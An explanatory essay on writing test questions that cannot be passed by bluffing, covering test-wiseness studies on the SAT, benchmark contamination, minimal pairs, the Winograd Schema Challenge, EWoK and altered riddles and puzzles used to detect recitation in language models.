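# Designing test questions that cannot be answered by bluffing

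## What it means to bluff a test question

A test question is meant to separate those who understand something from those who do not. Many questions do this badly because it is possible to answer correctly without understanding, by ruling out silly options, half-remembering a practice paper, or using clues in the question's wording. Examiners have known about this for decades. Developers of language models, the AI systems that read and write text, face the same problem because they judge their models largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and a model has usually read far more practice papers than any student.

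This example from a driving theory test illustrates the terms for the parts of a test question: "Why should a driver leave a bigger gap to the car in front when the road is wet?" The options are (a) rain makes the car heavier, (b) tyres grip a wet surface less well, so the car needs a longer distance to stop, (c) engines run faster in damp air, and (d) other drivers cannot hear the horn. An item is the whole test question, including everything needed to ask and score it. The stem is the part that states the question. Option (b) is the key, or correct option, and the other three are distractors.

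This item also contains a cue, a feature that points to the right answer without the understanding the examiner wanted to test. The right answer is the longest option and the only one that sounds like a textbook. A learner who picks it for that reason has bluffed, because they earned the credit without the understanding. Bluffing in this sense doesn't require intent. Many learners bluff while sincerely believing they know the answer, and a language model can bluff whether or not it has anything like intentions.

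For the purpose of writing test questions, understanding means using an idea correctly when the case changes. Tyres grip gravel poorly, so a driver on a dry road covered in loose gravel still needs the bigger gap used in rain. If the road is dry and clean, with rain forecast for the evening, the driver no longer has a reason to leave the bigger gap. A learner who has only linked the word "rain" with the phrase "bigger gap" will get the forecast case wrong. Whether any test can prove understanding in a deeper sense is a separate dispute.

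### Routes to a bluffed answer

Elimination is the bluffing method most people know from school. Two of the distractors above are absurd, so a learner who rules them out has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Language models can go further and often pick the correct answer when shown only the options.

A learner can also answer by recalling a similar question. After a week with a practice app, they may recognise the item and remember that the answer was "the one about grip". That is enough for full marks if the examiner has changed nothing important. Answering by association doesn't require having seen a similar question. "Wet road" often appears alongside "grip" and "stopping distance" in writing about driving, so an option containing those words looks right even to somebody who could not explain either of them.

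Test writers more easily overlook how much a stem can give away. The driving question includes the fact that a wet road calls for a bigger gap. A learner who would never have left one can accept that premise, give a plausible reason and score the same as a careful driver. Accepting premises out of habit does no harm on an ordinary test, because ordinary tests rarely contain false ones.

Test takers can't eliminate options when a question requires a free-text answer, but they can still bluff with fluent generalities. The answer "Wet conditions call for extra caution, since a safe driver always allows time to react" is true, but the same reasoning applies equally to fog or the street outside a school, and it doesn't mention grip. A hurried marker may well give it the point.

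*Truth Behind the Scene* (Pham, 2025) describes several of these habits in language models: memorising answers, relying on word cues, and preferring particular answer letters, such as "A" or "B", whatever the question. As a remedy, it proposes giving models deliberately misleading instructions and seeing whether their scores fall, but the proposal has no results so far.

### Test-wiseness and the missing passages

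Psychologists studied bluffing on tests long before language models existed. They call general skill at taking tests, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, test-wiseness. Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997), discuss it as a weakness of multiple-choice reading tests. Students learn that one question often gives away part of the answer to another, and Sorrells and Britton cite a finding that this happened on 25% of the items in the SAT, a US college admissions test.

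The best-known evidence comes from reading tests given without the passages. A student who has not seen the passage for an SAT reading question should do no better than chance. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) ran two experiments with 197 college students and found that they scored well above chance without the passages. Students who did well this way tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard with the passages tended to be hard without them too. Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the task depends substantially on factors other than understanding the passage.

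Katz and Lautenschlager measured the effect in a 1994 follow-up, which FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002) summarises. (FairTest campaigns against heavy reliance on such tests.) Students without the passages got 36% right on the old SAT and 43% on the revised version, the SAT-I. Guessing among five options would average 20%, so the revision had not fixed the problem.

*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993), a report for the Educational Testing Service, examined how students answer reading questions without the passages. Powers and Wilson gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools items like those planned for the revised SAT, without the passages, and then had them fill in a questionnaire about their methods. The two most common methods, which also worked best, were choosing answers consistent with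 the other questions and piecing together the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and options. According to Education Week (1994), Powers and Wilson compared 350 such students with 10,000 others who had taken the new test in trials. The students who had the passages did better, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. That is not a large advantage, though the comparison slightly favors the group without passages, because Powers and Wilson had picked able students for it.

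In a 1991 experiment, Katz and two colleagues shuffled the questions so that students could not easily use one to answer the next. According to FairTest, the shuffling did not significantly lower scores, and students still beat chance. So piecing the passage together cannot be the whole explanation, at least for the old SAT. The researchers suggested that item writers and students share much cultural knowledge, and that this narrows the range of sensible answers.

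Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin defended the test. In a 1994 commentary, they found that seven of the eight significant predictors of difficulty in SAT reading items were features of the passage or of its overlap with the answer options. They argued that students must therefore be using the text, even if they could often manage without it. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), they returned to the guessing studies and analysed how information from neighbouring items helps a guesser. Katz's side replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, again citing the high correlation between scores with and without passages.

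Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. Freedle and Kostin asked what students normally do, and most students quite likely read the passage. Whether a question can be bluffed matters more to an item writer than how often schoolchildren bluff, because the next answerer may be a different kind of reader. A fairly innocent explanation for the correlation is that rebuilding a missing passage from its questions takes verbal skill, so good readers are also good bluffers. A test can therefore rank students sensibly even if a single right answer is weak evidence that a student understood a particular passage.

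*World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) shows that computer systems can also answer some reading questions without the passage. For each question, the paper calculates an expected number of options, which is roughly how many answers such a system has not ruled out. When that number was low, people could often answer without the passage too. Test designers can therefore use an inexpensive program to flag items that human candidates could bluff.

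### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that an answerer who understands passes an item with probability *u*, and a bluffer passes it with probability *g*. A pass then multiplies the odds that the answerer understands by *u*/*g*:

odds after a pass = odds before × *u*/*g*

Suppose half of 200 learners understand stopping distances. If *u* = 0.95, 95 of the 100 who understand will pass. If *g* = 0.25, the chance of guessing blindly among four options, 25 of the other 100 will pass too. A learner who passes therefore has a 95/120, or 0.79, probability of understanding. If a rewritten item lowers *g* to 0.05, only 5 learners who don't understand will pass, and the probability rises to 95/100, or 0.95.

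Raising *u* cannot achieve this. If every learner who understood passed, while *g* stayed at 0.25, the probability would rise only from 0.79 to 0.80. Nearly all the gain in making a pass meaningful comes from lowering *g*.

The reading studies suggest realistic values. *STARC* (2020) presents a scheme for planning the answer options of reading questions. In its experiments, people who had not seen the passage scored 32.1% on OneStopQA, a question set written under that scheme, and 39.5% on RACE, an older set drawn from English exams in China. *PoTeC*, a German study of eye movements during reading, included an online check in which people answered the text questions without the texts. They scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and graduates did no better than anyone else. The last column below applies the formula to each figure, assuming even odds beforehand and *u* = 0.95.

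| Reading questions | Source | Chance | Right without the passage | Probability of understanding after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-I | FairTest | 20% | 43% | 0.69 |
| RACE | *STARC* | 25% | 39.5% | 0.71 |
| Old SAT | FairTest | 20% | 36% | 0.73 |
| OneStopQA | *STARC* | 25% | 32.1% | 0.75 |
| PoTeC | *PoTeC* | 25% | about 25% | 0.79 |

The SAT-I comes out below PoTeC even though its questions have five options and PoTeC's have four. Extra options help only if some candidates choose them. The figures in the last column are probably optimistic. In a real exam, a candidate who doesn't understand the passage can still look for an option that repeats its words, so their *g* may well be higher than that of someone who never saw the text.

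Difficulty is different from *g*, although people often treat a hard question as a safe one. An item is hard when few answerers have the knowledge, or when even those who have it often slip, but neither prevents bluffing. *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (2020) gives an example from university mathematics, where students had to pick out a line of a proof. A colleague objected that a test-wise student could game the question, and the researchers conceded that the right line was the first one to contain the word "bounded". Although most people find proof hard, a student could answer this question just by looking for that word.

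An easy question can also be hard to bluff. Anyone who has read the story can answer "What did the woman leave on the kitchen table?", but someone who hasn't has almost no chance, unless the answer is something predictable, like her keys. If people who understand pass a hard item 60% of the time and bluffers pass it 50% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the test-taker understands by 1.2. A pass on an easy item with *u* = 0.99 and *g* = 0.05 multiplies those odds by almost 20.

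### Items in the training data

The value of *g* depends on who is bluffing. An item that cannot be answered by elimination may still be easy for someone who has seen it before, which is a constant concern when testing language models. A model learns from an enormous body of text, called its training data, which ends at a date called the training cutoff. Contamination means that the training data included test items, often with their answers. If a model has memorised an item, *g* and *u*/*g* are both close to 1, so a pass leaves the odds almost unchanged.

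Developers seldom publish their training data in full, so outsiders have to estimate which test items it contains. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for each item's question and correct answer and had a language model judge whether the results contained the item, exactly or nearly so. Pages that only stated the relevant fact did not count, because learning a fact from a page is ordinary learning. They found online 47% of the items in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The true share may be higher, because human annotators who checked the method found that it missed many items that were on the web, while 86% of the items it flagged were there.

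Balepur and colleagues also found that models tend to score higher on contaminated items. Some of that gap may arise because the questions people copy around the web are easier to begin with. Contamination also does not always change a result. *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans* (2024) gives scores for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with and without the contaminated questions. On the SAT and the verbal part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, the scores were identical. On the LSAT, the law school test, GPT-4 did slightly better on the questions it had not seen. Its scores on these tests therefore did not come mainly from remembering those particular questions.

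Writing new items after a model's training cutoff prevents it from having memorized those exact items, although it may still find them if they are online and it can search the web during the test. This precaution is much less effective against recall of answers to similar questions. A model trained on thousands of driving tests has seen the answer to a stopping-distance question many times, even if the question was written this morning.

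## Pairs of questions that differ in one detail

An examiner can catch the learner who has only linked "rain" with "bigger gap" by asking about rain that is falling and rain that is still on its way:

- After a dry week, rain is falling. Does a driver need a bigger gap than usual?
- After a dry week, rain is forecast. Does a driver need a bigger gap than usual?

The correct answers are yes and no. Two items like these, which differ in one small detail and have different correct answers, form a minimal pair. The learner says yes to both and gets one right. That scores 50% if the examiner counts items, no better than tossing a coin, but 0% if the examiner gives credit only when both answers are right. A learner who always says no, or who follows any other cue in the items' shared wording, gets the same scores, because they give the same answer twice and one of those answers is wrong.

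| Answerer | Right by item | Right by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the changed detail | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses each item at random | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses one item and gives the opposite answer to the other | 50% | 50% |
| Understands, but slips on 5% of items | 95% | about 90% |

A pair of two-option questions detects random guessing about as well as a single four-option question. Starting from even odds, passing the pair gives a probability of understanding of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.25), or 0.78, compared with 0.79 for the single question. The pair is better at detecting an answerer who ignores the detail that differs, because their chance of passing, *g*, falls to zero, so a pass rules them out.

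The third row of the table shows why presentation matters. An answerer who knows that two items are a pair, and that their answers differ, needs only one good guess to get both right. *SciTrue* (2026), which describes an entry in a contest on checking scientific claims against tables and figures, suggests how much such knowledge can raise a score. The contest was scored by pair. Combining several models got 72% to 73% of pairs right, and adding a "pair prior" raised this to 93.5%. The prior is presumably an assumption about how the two answers in a pair relate. If so, a good part of the final score came from knowing how the test was built. An examiner can avoid the problem by asking the two items in separate sessions, or at least by scattering them among others whose answers don't alternate.

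### The Winograd schema

The best-known minimal pairs in AI are about pronouns. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern give this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to decide what "it" refers to. The answer is obviously the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Levesque and colleagues call "big" the special word, "small" its alternate, and the whole pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. His 1972 thesis contained a harder one, in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

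A valid schema must have a sentence that mentions two parties of the same sort, such as two women or two objects, and contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. The question asks which one it refers to. Swapping the special word for the alternate must change the answer and still leave a sensible sentence. Ordinary readers should find both answers so obvious that they don't notice the ambiguity. The schema should also be "Google-proof", meaning that simply counting which words occur together in a large body of text doesn't reveal the answer.

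The rejected examples illustrate the last condition. In one pair, women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant in one version and carcinogenic in the other. This is a valid minimal pair, but only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so an answerer can get both versions right without reading the rest of the sentence. Scoring by pair doesn't prevent this, because the changed word gives away the answer in each version. Levesque and colleagues also reject a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since writing about racecars often mentions speed. They replace the racecar with a delivery truck.

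Other candidate pairs fail because one of the two questions is ambiguous. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" refers to Bill. If "jealous" is changed to "pleased", "he" could refer to either of them.

Levesque and colleagues offered the challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. They disliked that test partly because it rewards deception, since a machine has to invent personal details such as its height and childhood. Conversation also leaves too much room for evasion. They point to ELIZA, a 1966 program that some people took for a psychiatrist although it did little more than encourage them to keep talking, and to a yearly contest in which programs filled the judges' five minutes with jokes and canned small talk. Even after a long conversation, two judges may disagree about the same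 transcript. A pronoun question has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and anyone can mark it.

Levesque and colleagues' version of the test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. The random choice is enough to keep cues in the shared wording from helping a contestant on average, because such a cue is right exactly half the time. But it means that each sentence is scored separately rather than as part of a pair. Levesque and colleagues believed that a contestant would have to work out what was happening in the sentence to beat chance, and for a few years no result contradicted them.

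### How machines passed it

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, two of whom had helped create the challenge, describe how the schemas were written. Ernest Davis wrote most of them in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three schemas an hour. It was harder than anyone had expected. He and his colleagues liked "Tom's books are full of mistakes", followed by "some of them are quite foolish" or "some of them are quite worthless". But people say "foolish mistake" far more often than "foolish book", which gives the answer away, and they found no way to fix this. The standard collection has 273 sentences.

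The only formal contest took place in 2016. Six programs answered 60 pronoun questions in a preliminary round, which used single sentences instead of pairs. The best program got 58%, and none advanced to the round with schemas. In May 2019 a system scored 72.5% on the 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1%. Both used language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text and then on questions of this kind.

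In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge given the right resources. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, did build the first system to do much better than chance, and he was later first author of the account of the challenge's defeat. Kocijan and colleagues concede that the critics were right and that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning.

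The items were part of the problem. Human annotators found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be answered from simple associations, despite the experts' care. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A test-taker can guess that "it" is the roof because people repair roofs and rarely repair trees.

A collection of 273 sentences was also too small for training. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced about 44,000 similar problems and a filtering algorithm, AfLite, intended to remove items that a system could answer from accidental patterns in the wording. Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches*. Paid crowd workers wrote the sentences as twins, and other workers checked them. AfLite then trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the items, tested them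 on the rest, and discarded the items that too many classifiers got right.

The filter evaluated each item separately, so it often discarded one twin and kept the other. Of the 1,267 items in WinoGrande's development set, which researchers use to check models before the final test, only 568 still have their twin. An item without its twin loses the pair's protection, because there is no longer a matching item in which the same cue in the wording points to the wrong answer.

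### Scoring both twins

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, gave each group of related items the score of its lowest-scoring item, so a pair earned a point only if both answers were right. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on WinoGrande and scored it both this way and item by item, using only items with a twin. Leaving out the items without a twin lowered its item-by-item score on WinoGrande from 78.3% to 71.5%, which suggests that those items were easier.

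They also ran two blind tests, in which they hid part of each item to see whether the model needed it. One removed the two nouns from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and still asked the model to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". People can't sensibly answer either version, so a model without cues should get about 25% of pairs right.

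| Items | By item | By pair | By pair, nouns removed | By pair, only the part with the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas | 89.7% | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Original schemas without the 37 | 89.5% | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The experts' schemas contained more usable cues than the crowd workers' filtered items, and dropping the 37 associative sentences removed only some of those cues. The model got the trophy pair right in both blind tests. Elazar and colleagues suspect that it had memorised this famous example from the web, which more careful writing could not have prevented.

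In a further experiment, they skipped the extra training. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the special word, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two candidates for that word. For example, they tested whether "large" or "small" was more likely to follow "the trophy is too ...". Six models from 2018 and 2019 scored between 53% and 59% by item on WinoGrande, and between 8% and 21% by pair, where random guessing would score 25%.

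Elazar and colleagues describe this as random performance, but the two scores together reveal something more specific. The item score is the share of pairs with both answers right plus half the share with exactly one right. Therefore:

share of pairs with exactly one right = 2 × (item score − pair score)

A random guesser gets exactly one question right in 50% of pairs. ALBERT-base, the weakest of the six models, did so in about 90%, which is twice the difference between its accuracy on single questions (52.8%) and on whole pairs (7.6%). In those pairs it picked the same word whichever noun was in the sentence, as a model that ignores the changed detail would. Neither score alone would have shown this. A pair score well below chance suggests a fixed preference more than guesswork.

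The same models did better on the original schemas, where the best got 57.6% of pairs right. Elazar and colleagues attribute the difference to the cues, but they acknowledge that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural, which may also have lowered scores there. One WinoGrande question is about which of two properties, one steel and one wooden, was harder.

### Editing and rewording existing items

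Writing good pairs from scratch is slow, so researchers began to make them from existing tests. In 2020 Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which someone who knows the material makes small edits to an existing test item that usually change its correct answer. The edited items show whether a model that succeeds on the original also succeeds on slightly different versions. According to Elazar and colleagues, however, work of this kind typically reported a separate score for the edited items without matching them to the originals. Two separate averages cannot show how often a model got both members of a pair right.

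Other researchers reworded items while keeping the answer the same. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models did well on standard tests of what a pronoun refers to, but often failed after slight changes unlikely to trouble a person. The same year, researchers paraphrased every item in WinoGrande's validation set, and all the models they tested did significantly worse on the paraphrases. They also matched items against the models' training data and found that memorisation explained very little of the difference.

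Some of these drops look like contamination but come from sensitivity to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered the original question correctly and failed a paraphrase, but in many other cases they failed the original and answered the paraphrase correctly. Memorising the original can't explain the second pattern, so a drop alone doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original wording.

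The effect on scores also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers general benchmarks, typos and odd spacing lowered even the largest models' scores by several points, while paraphrases written by a language model lowered scores comparatively little and occasionally raised them. A paraphrase that lowers scores a lot is therefore worth checking, since it may have made the question harder or changed its meaning. Rewordings that preserve the answer are control edits. They serve a different purpose from minimal pairs, because a model that always answers "the trophy" passes every control edit of the first trophy question.

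### Crossing two contexts with two answers

When a tester scores a minimal pair by comparing probabilities, a model's general preference for one word can hide its sensitivity to the changed detail. Suppose a model assigns a higher probability to sentences with "left" than to sentences with "right", whatever the situation. It will choose "left" in both halves of the pair and score zero, even if the changed detail shifts its probabilities slightly in the correct direction.

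Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, avoid this problem by varying both the context and the target sentence. Each item has two of each, and each target fits only one context. In one example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The piano is then to Ali's right after the left turn and to Ali's left after the right turn. The table gives invented probabilities for a model that favours "left".

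| Context | "The piano is right of Ali" | "The piano is left of Ali" |
|---|---|---|
| Ali turns left | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Ali turns right | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In each row, the model gives the "left" sentence the higher probability, which is wrong in the first context. EWoK instead compares the probabilities in each column. The "right" sentence is more probable after a left turn and the "left" sentence is more probable after a right turn, so the model is correct in both comparisons.

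A little algebra shows why this works. Suppose the logarithm of the probability that a model gives target *T* after context *C* is the sum of three parts:

log *P*(*T* | *C*) = *a*(*T*) + *b*(*C*) + *m*(*C*, *T*)

Here *a* is the model's general preference for the target, *b* is the boost that the context gives to any target, and *m* is how well the two fit together. Comparing one target across two contexts cancels *a*(*T*). The difference between the contexts, *b*(*C*₁) − *b*(*C*₂), remains, but it favors the correct choice for one target and the wrong choice for the other. So if *m* is the same for every pairing, the model gets exactly one of the two comparisons right.

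EWoK awards half a point for one correct match and a full point for two, so a model that ignores the relation between context and target scores 50%. This is more lenient than pair scoring, and the difference can be large. In one version of the test, Ivanova and colleagues asked models to rate the plausibility of each combination from 1 to 5. Many models gave the same rating every time, which counted as a tie and earned half a point. When ties earned nothing, the score of the best model, Llama 3 70B, fell to 59%, and MPT-7B's fell to 2%.

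For the main results, Ivanova and colleagues generated 4,374 items from 880 templates, covering 11 areas of everyday knowledge such as social relations and the properties of materials. They tested 20 openly available models by comparing probabilities, and had 1,262 people rate plausibility. People scored 0.95 and the best model 0.80. Models did best on social interactions, averaging 0.86, and worst on spatial relations, where they averaged 0.62 and people scored 0.96. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about newer ones. The comparison with people is also slightly inexact because the two groups did different tasks, although the models generally did even worse when they had to give ratings.

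Templates let the researchers swap names and objects freely. Five versions of the test differed only in these fillers, yet some models' scores varied by 0.07 between versions. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the choice of fillers. Swaps can also make the answer key wrong. In one template, an object is inside a container and a person cannot see it, which is marked plausible in the answer key. That is reasonable for a small object in a closed box, but raters disagreed when the object was a cooler and the container was a car, because a cooler is large and a car has windows.

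### Cues in the edits

The edit that produces the second question in a pair can itself give away the answer. Suppose an editor turns every "yes" item into a "no" item by inserting "not". A model that answers "no" whenever a question contains "not", and "yes" otherwise, will get every pair right, as with the pregnant women and the carcinogenic pills. The editor can break the pattern by writing an equal number of pairs in which the version with "not" has the answer "yes", and by changing some answers without any negation.

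Ivanova and colleagues labelled each pair by its kind of edit for this reason. Some edits use opposites, some use negation, and some swap two names, as when "Ann pays Bob" becomes "Bob pays Ann". Model accuracy depended on the kind of edit, often in a different way from human accuracy. Swapping names is useful because both versions contain the same words, so they can't be distinguished by a cue that depends on a single word.

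### Preferring a sentence and writing it

Comparing probabilities shows which of two given sentences a model assigns a higher probability, but in ordinary use the model writes its own sentences and may never produce either one. In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested whether this matters by looking for errors they knew translation systems almost never make.

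One such fault was the vague use of *Ding*, the German word for "thing". Vamvas and Sennrich took German translations written by people, replaced a random noun in each with *Ding*, and checked which version an English-to-German system assigned a higher probability. They tested large systems and smaller "distilled" ones trained on the large systems' translations. The distilled systems don't have a habit of writing *Ding*, but they gave the correct sentence the higher probability only 94.7% of the time, which wrongly suggests that they do. A second test, using a grammatical mistake that the systems hardly ever make, was misleading in the same way, with the correct sentence rated more probable 91.2% of the time.

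Vamvas and Sennrich attribute the false alarms to the human-written sentences. A translation system in use continues its own output, and a distilled system has never trained on human translations, so its ranking of two unfamiliar sentences does not reliably predict what it would produce. When they rebuilt the pairs from machine translations, the distilled systems scored the correct version higher 98.7% of the time in the *Ding* test and 99.6% in the grammar test.

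These errors made the systems look worse than they were, but pairs can also make a system look better than it is. A model may rank the right sentence above the wrong one in a pair, yet write a third sentence that is wrong in another way when it writes freely. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-generated pairs for predicting what a model will write, and human-written pairs for testing how it handles unusual text. They also advise checking any conclusion against what the model actually writes. Some errors remained with better pairs. On pairs that tested whether a translation had lost the German prefix *un-*, which reverses the meaning of a word, the distilled systems rose from 78.3% to 93.9%, and the remaining errors fit a mistake that translation systems really make.

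## Well-known problems with one condition changed

An examiner can learn more from a minimal pair when one of its items is famous. In a popular internet riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? The published answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. If the second "Sunday" is changed to "Monday", there is nothing to explain, because Monday is the day after Sunday. A careful reader will see that, but someone who recognises the riddle and repeats the published answer will still explain it with the horse's name.

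To build such an item, the writer picks a problem whose solution appears on many websites, changes one condition so that this solution is wrong, and predicts what someone repeating it from memory would answer. A wrong answer that matches the prediction probably came from reciting the remembered solution. With an ordinary item, the examiner usually can't tell whether a wrong answer came from ignorance, a slip or a guess.

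The answer format affects how strongly a wrong answer that matches the published solution suggests reciting. Suppose 90% of reciters' wrong answers match, but only 5% of other people's do. A match then multiplies the odds that the answerer was reciting by 0.90/0.05, or 18. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong answer matches, so a match doesn't help distinguish reciting from other mistakes. The technique therefore works best with free-text answers.

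### Arithmetic in base nine

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of whole tasks. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" stands for nine. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes 10, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes 10 again. A solver who falls back on ordinary arithmetic will write 89, which isn't a valid base-nine number because it contains the digit 9.

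A model might fail here because it can't add in base nine or because it misinterprets "base nine". Wu and colleagues separated these explanations with a comprehension check, an easier question that depends only on the changed rule. For example, a tester can ask which number follows 18 in base nine (the answer is 20). If a model answers correctly but still writes 89 for the sum, it has failed at applying the rule to addition.

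Across 11 tasks, the models, including GPT-4, had some success with the changed versions but did substantially worse than on the usual ones. They may still have had a general method, since most people who add reliably in base ten would also make mistakes in base nine from lack of practice. Altered riddles avoid this difficulty when they are easier than the originals.

### The Riddle Riddle

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet, including the cowboy riddle, and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Nine language models answered all 60 riddles, original and altered, ten times each. They had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. In a parallel experiment, 100 adults at Princeton University each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit.

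A model judge, a language model that grades free-text answers, scored the models' responses and recorded whether each explanation took the question literally or looked for a trick. Its scores agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 240 responses.

The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the originals. Overall scores would have hidden this difference, since the models scored 67.9% and people 65.8%. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. People's errors on the originals were more mixed, with 57.6% coming from taking a trick question literally.

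Fascendini and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the originals. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. The second column of the table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost word for word.

| Answerer | Originals completed from memory | Right on originals | Right on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
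| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models that had memorised more riddles tended to solve more originals. This is weak evidence of recitation, because a stronger model may be better at both memorising and solving. Comparing results riddle by riddle gives stronger evidence. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. For a model that would otherwise have an even chance on each, that means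 about a 59% chance on the original and 43% on the altered version. General ability should help with both versions, so it can't easily explain why better recall went with more success on the originals and less on the altered versions.

Still, a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always repeat the memorized answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of riddles from memory, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Opus about 35%.

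The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The researchers dropped the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, so participants in the remaining trials mostly had no published answer to recite. Their 80.5% score shows that ordinary readers can solve the altered riddles, which the test needs, but not that someone who knew the original by heart would notice the change.

None of the models used a thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. They also had to give a single answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left little room to reconsider. The scores therefore reflect quick answers and may understate what the models can do.

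Some items also had more than one logically valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one per item, but they found the others while marking and accepted them too in their main results. Models did worse on the altered versions whether or not the extra answers were accepted. A few answer keys remain doubtful. One original item asks whether a circle, a square or a triangle is the largest, and the answer is the triangle because its name has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. "Rectangle" is also the longest name, so an answerer who still counts letters gets it right.

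Another original riddle mentions a railroad crossing and asks, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The solution is to spell the word "that". The altered version asks about T's, and the keyed answer is no, because "that" contains a T. This answer relies on the same trick as the original, although the study classes it as literal. An item writer should check that both the remembered answer and the remembered method are wrong for the altered version.

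### Puzzles made trivial

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) altered 97 well-known logic puzzles to make their answers obvious, and called the altered versions unpuzzles. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

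The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference would be zero. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of these to zero.

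The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it did so by adapting the old proof. It found that the proof no longer ruled out an all-maroon island and concluded that one was possible, without describing any meetings that would produce it. An examiner who marked only the final answer would have missed this gap in the reasoning.

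As a control, Malek and colleagues also changed the setting and wording of 64 unpuzzles but kept the logic. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. If models failed only because the unpuzzles were hard, this rewording shouldn't help.

| Model | Original puzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (64) | Same 64, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |
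| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
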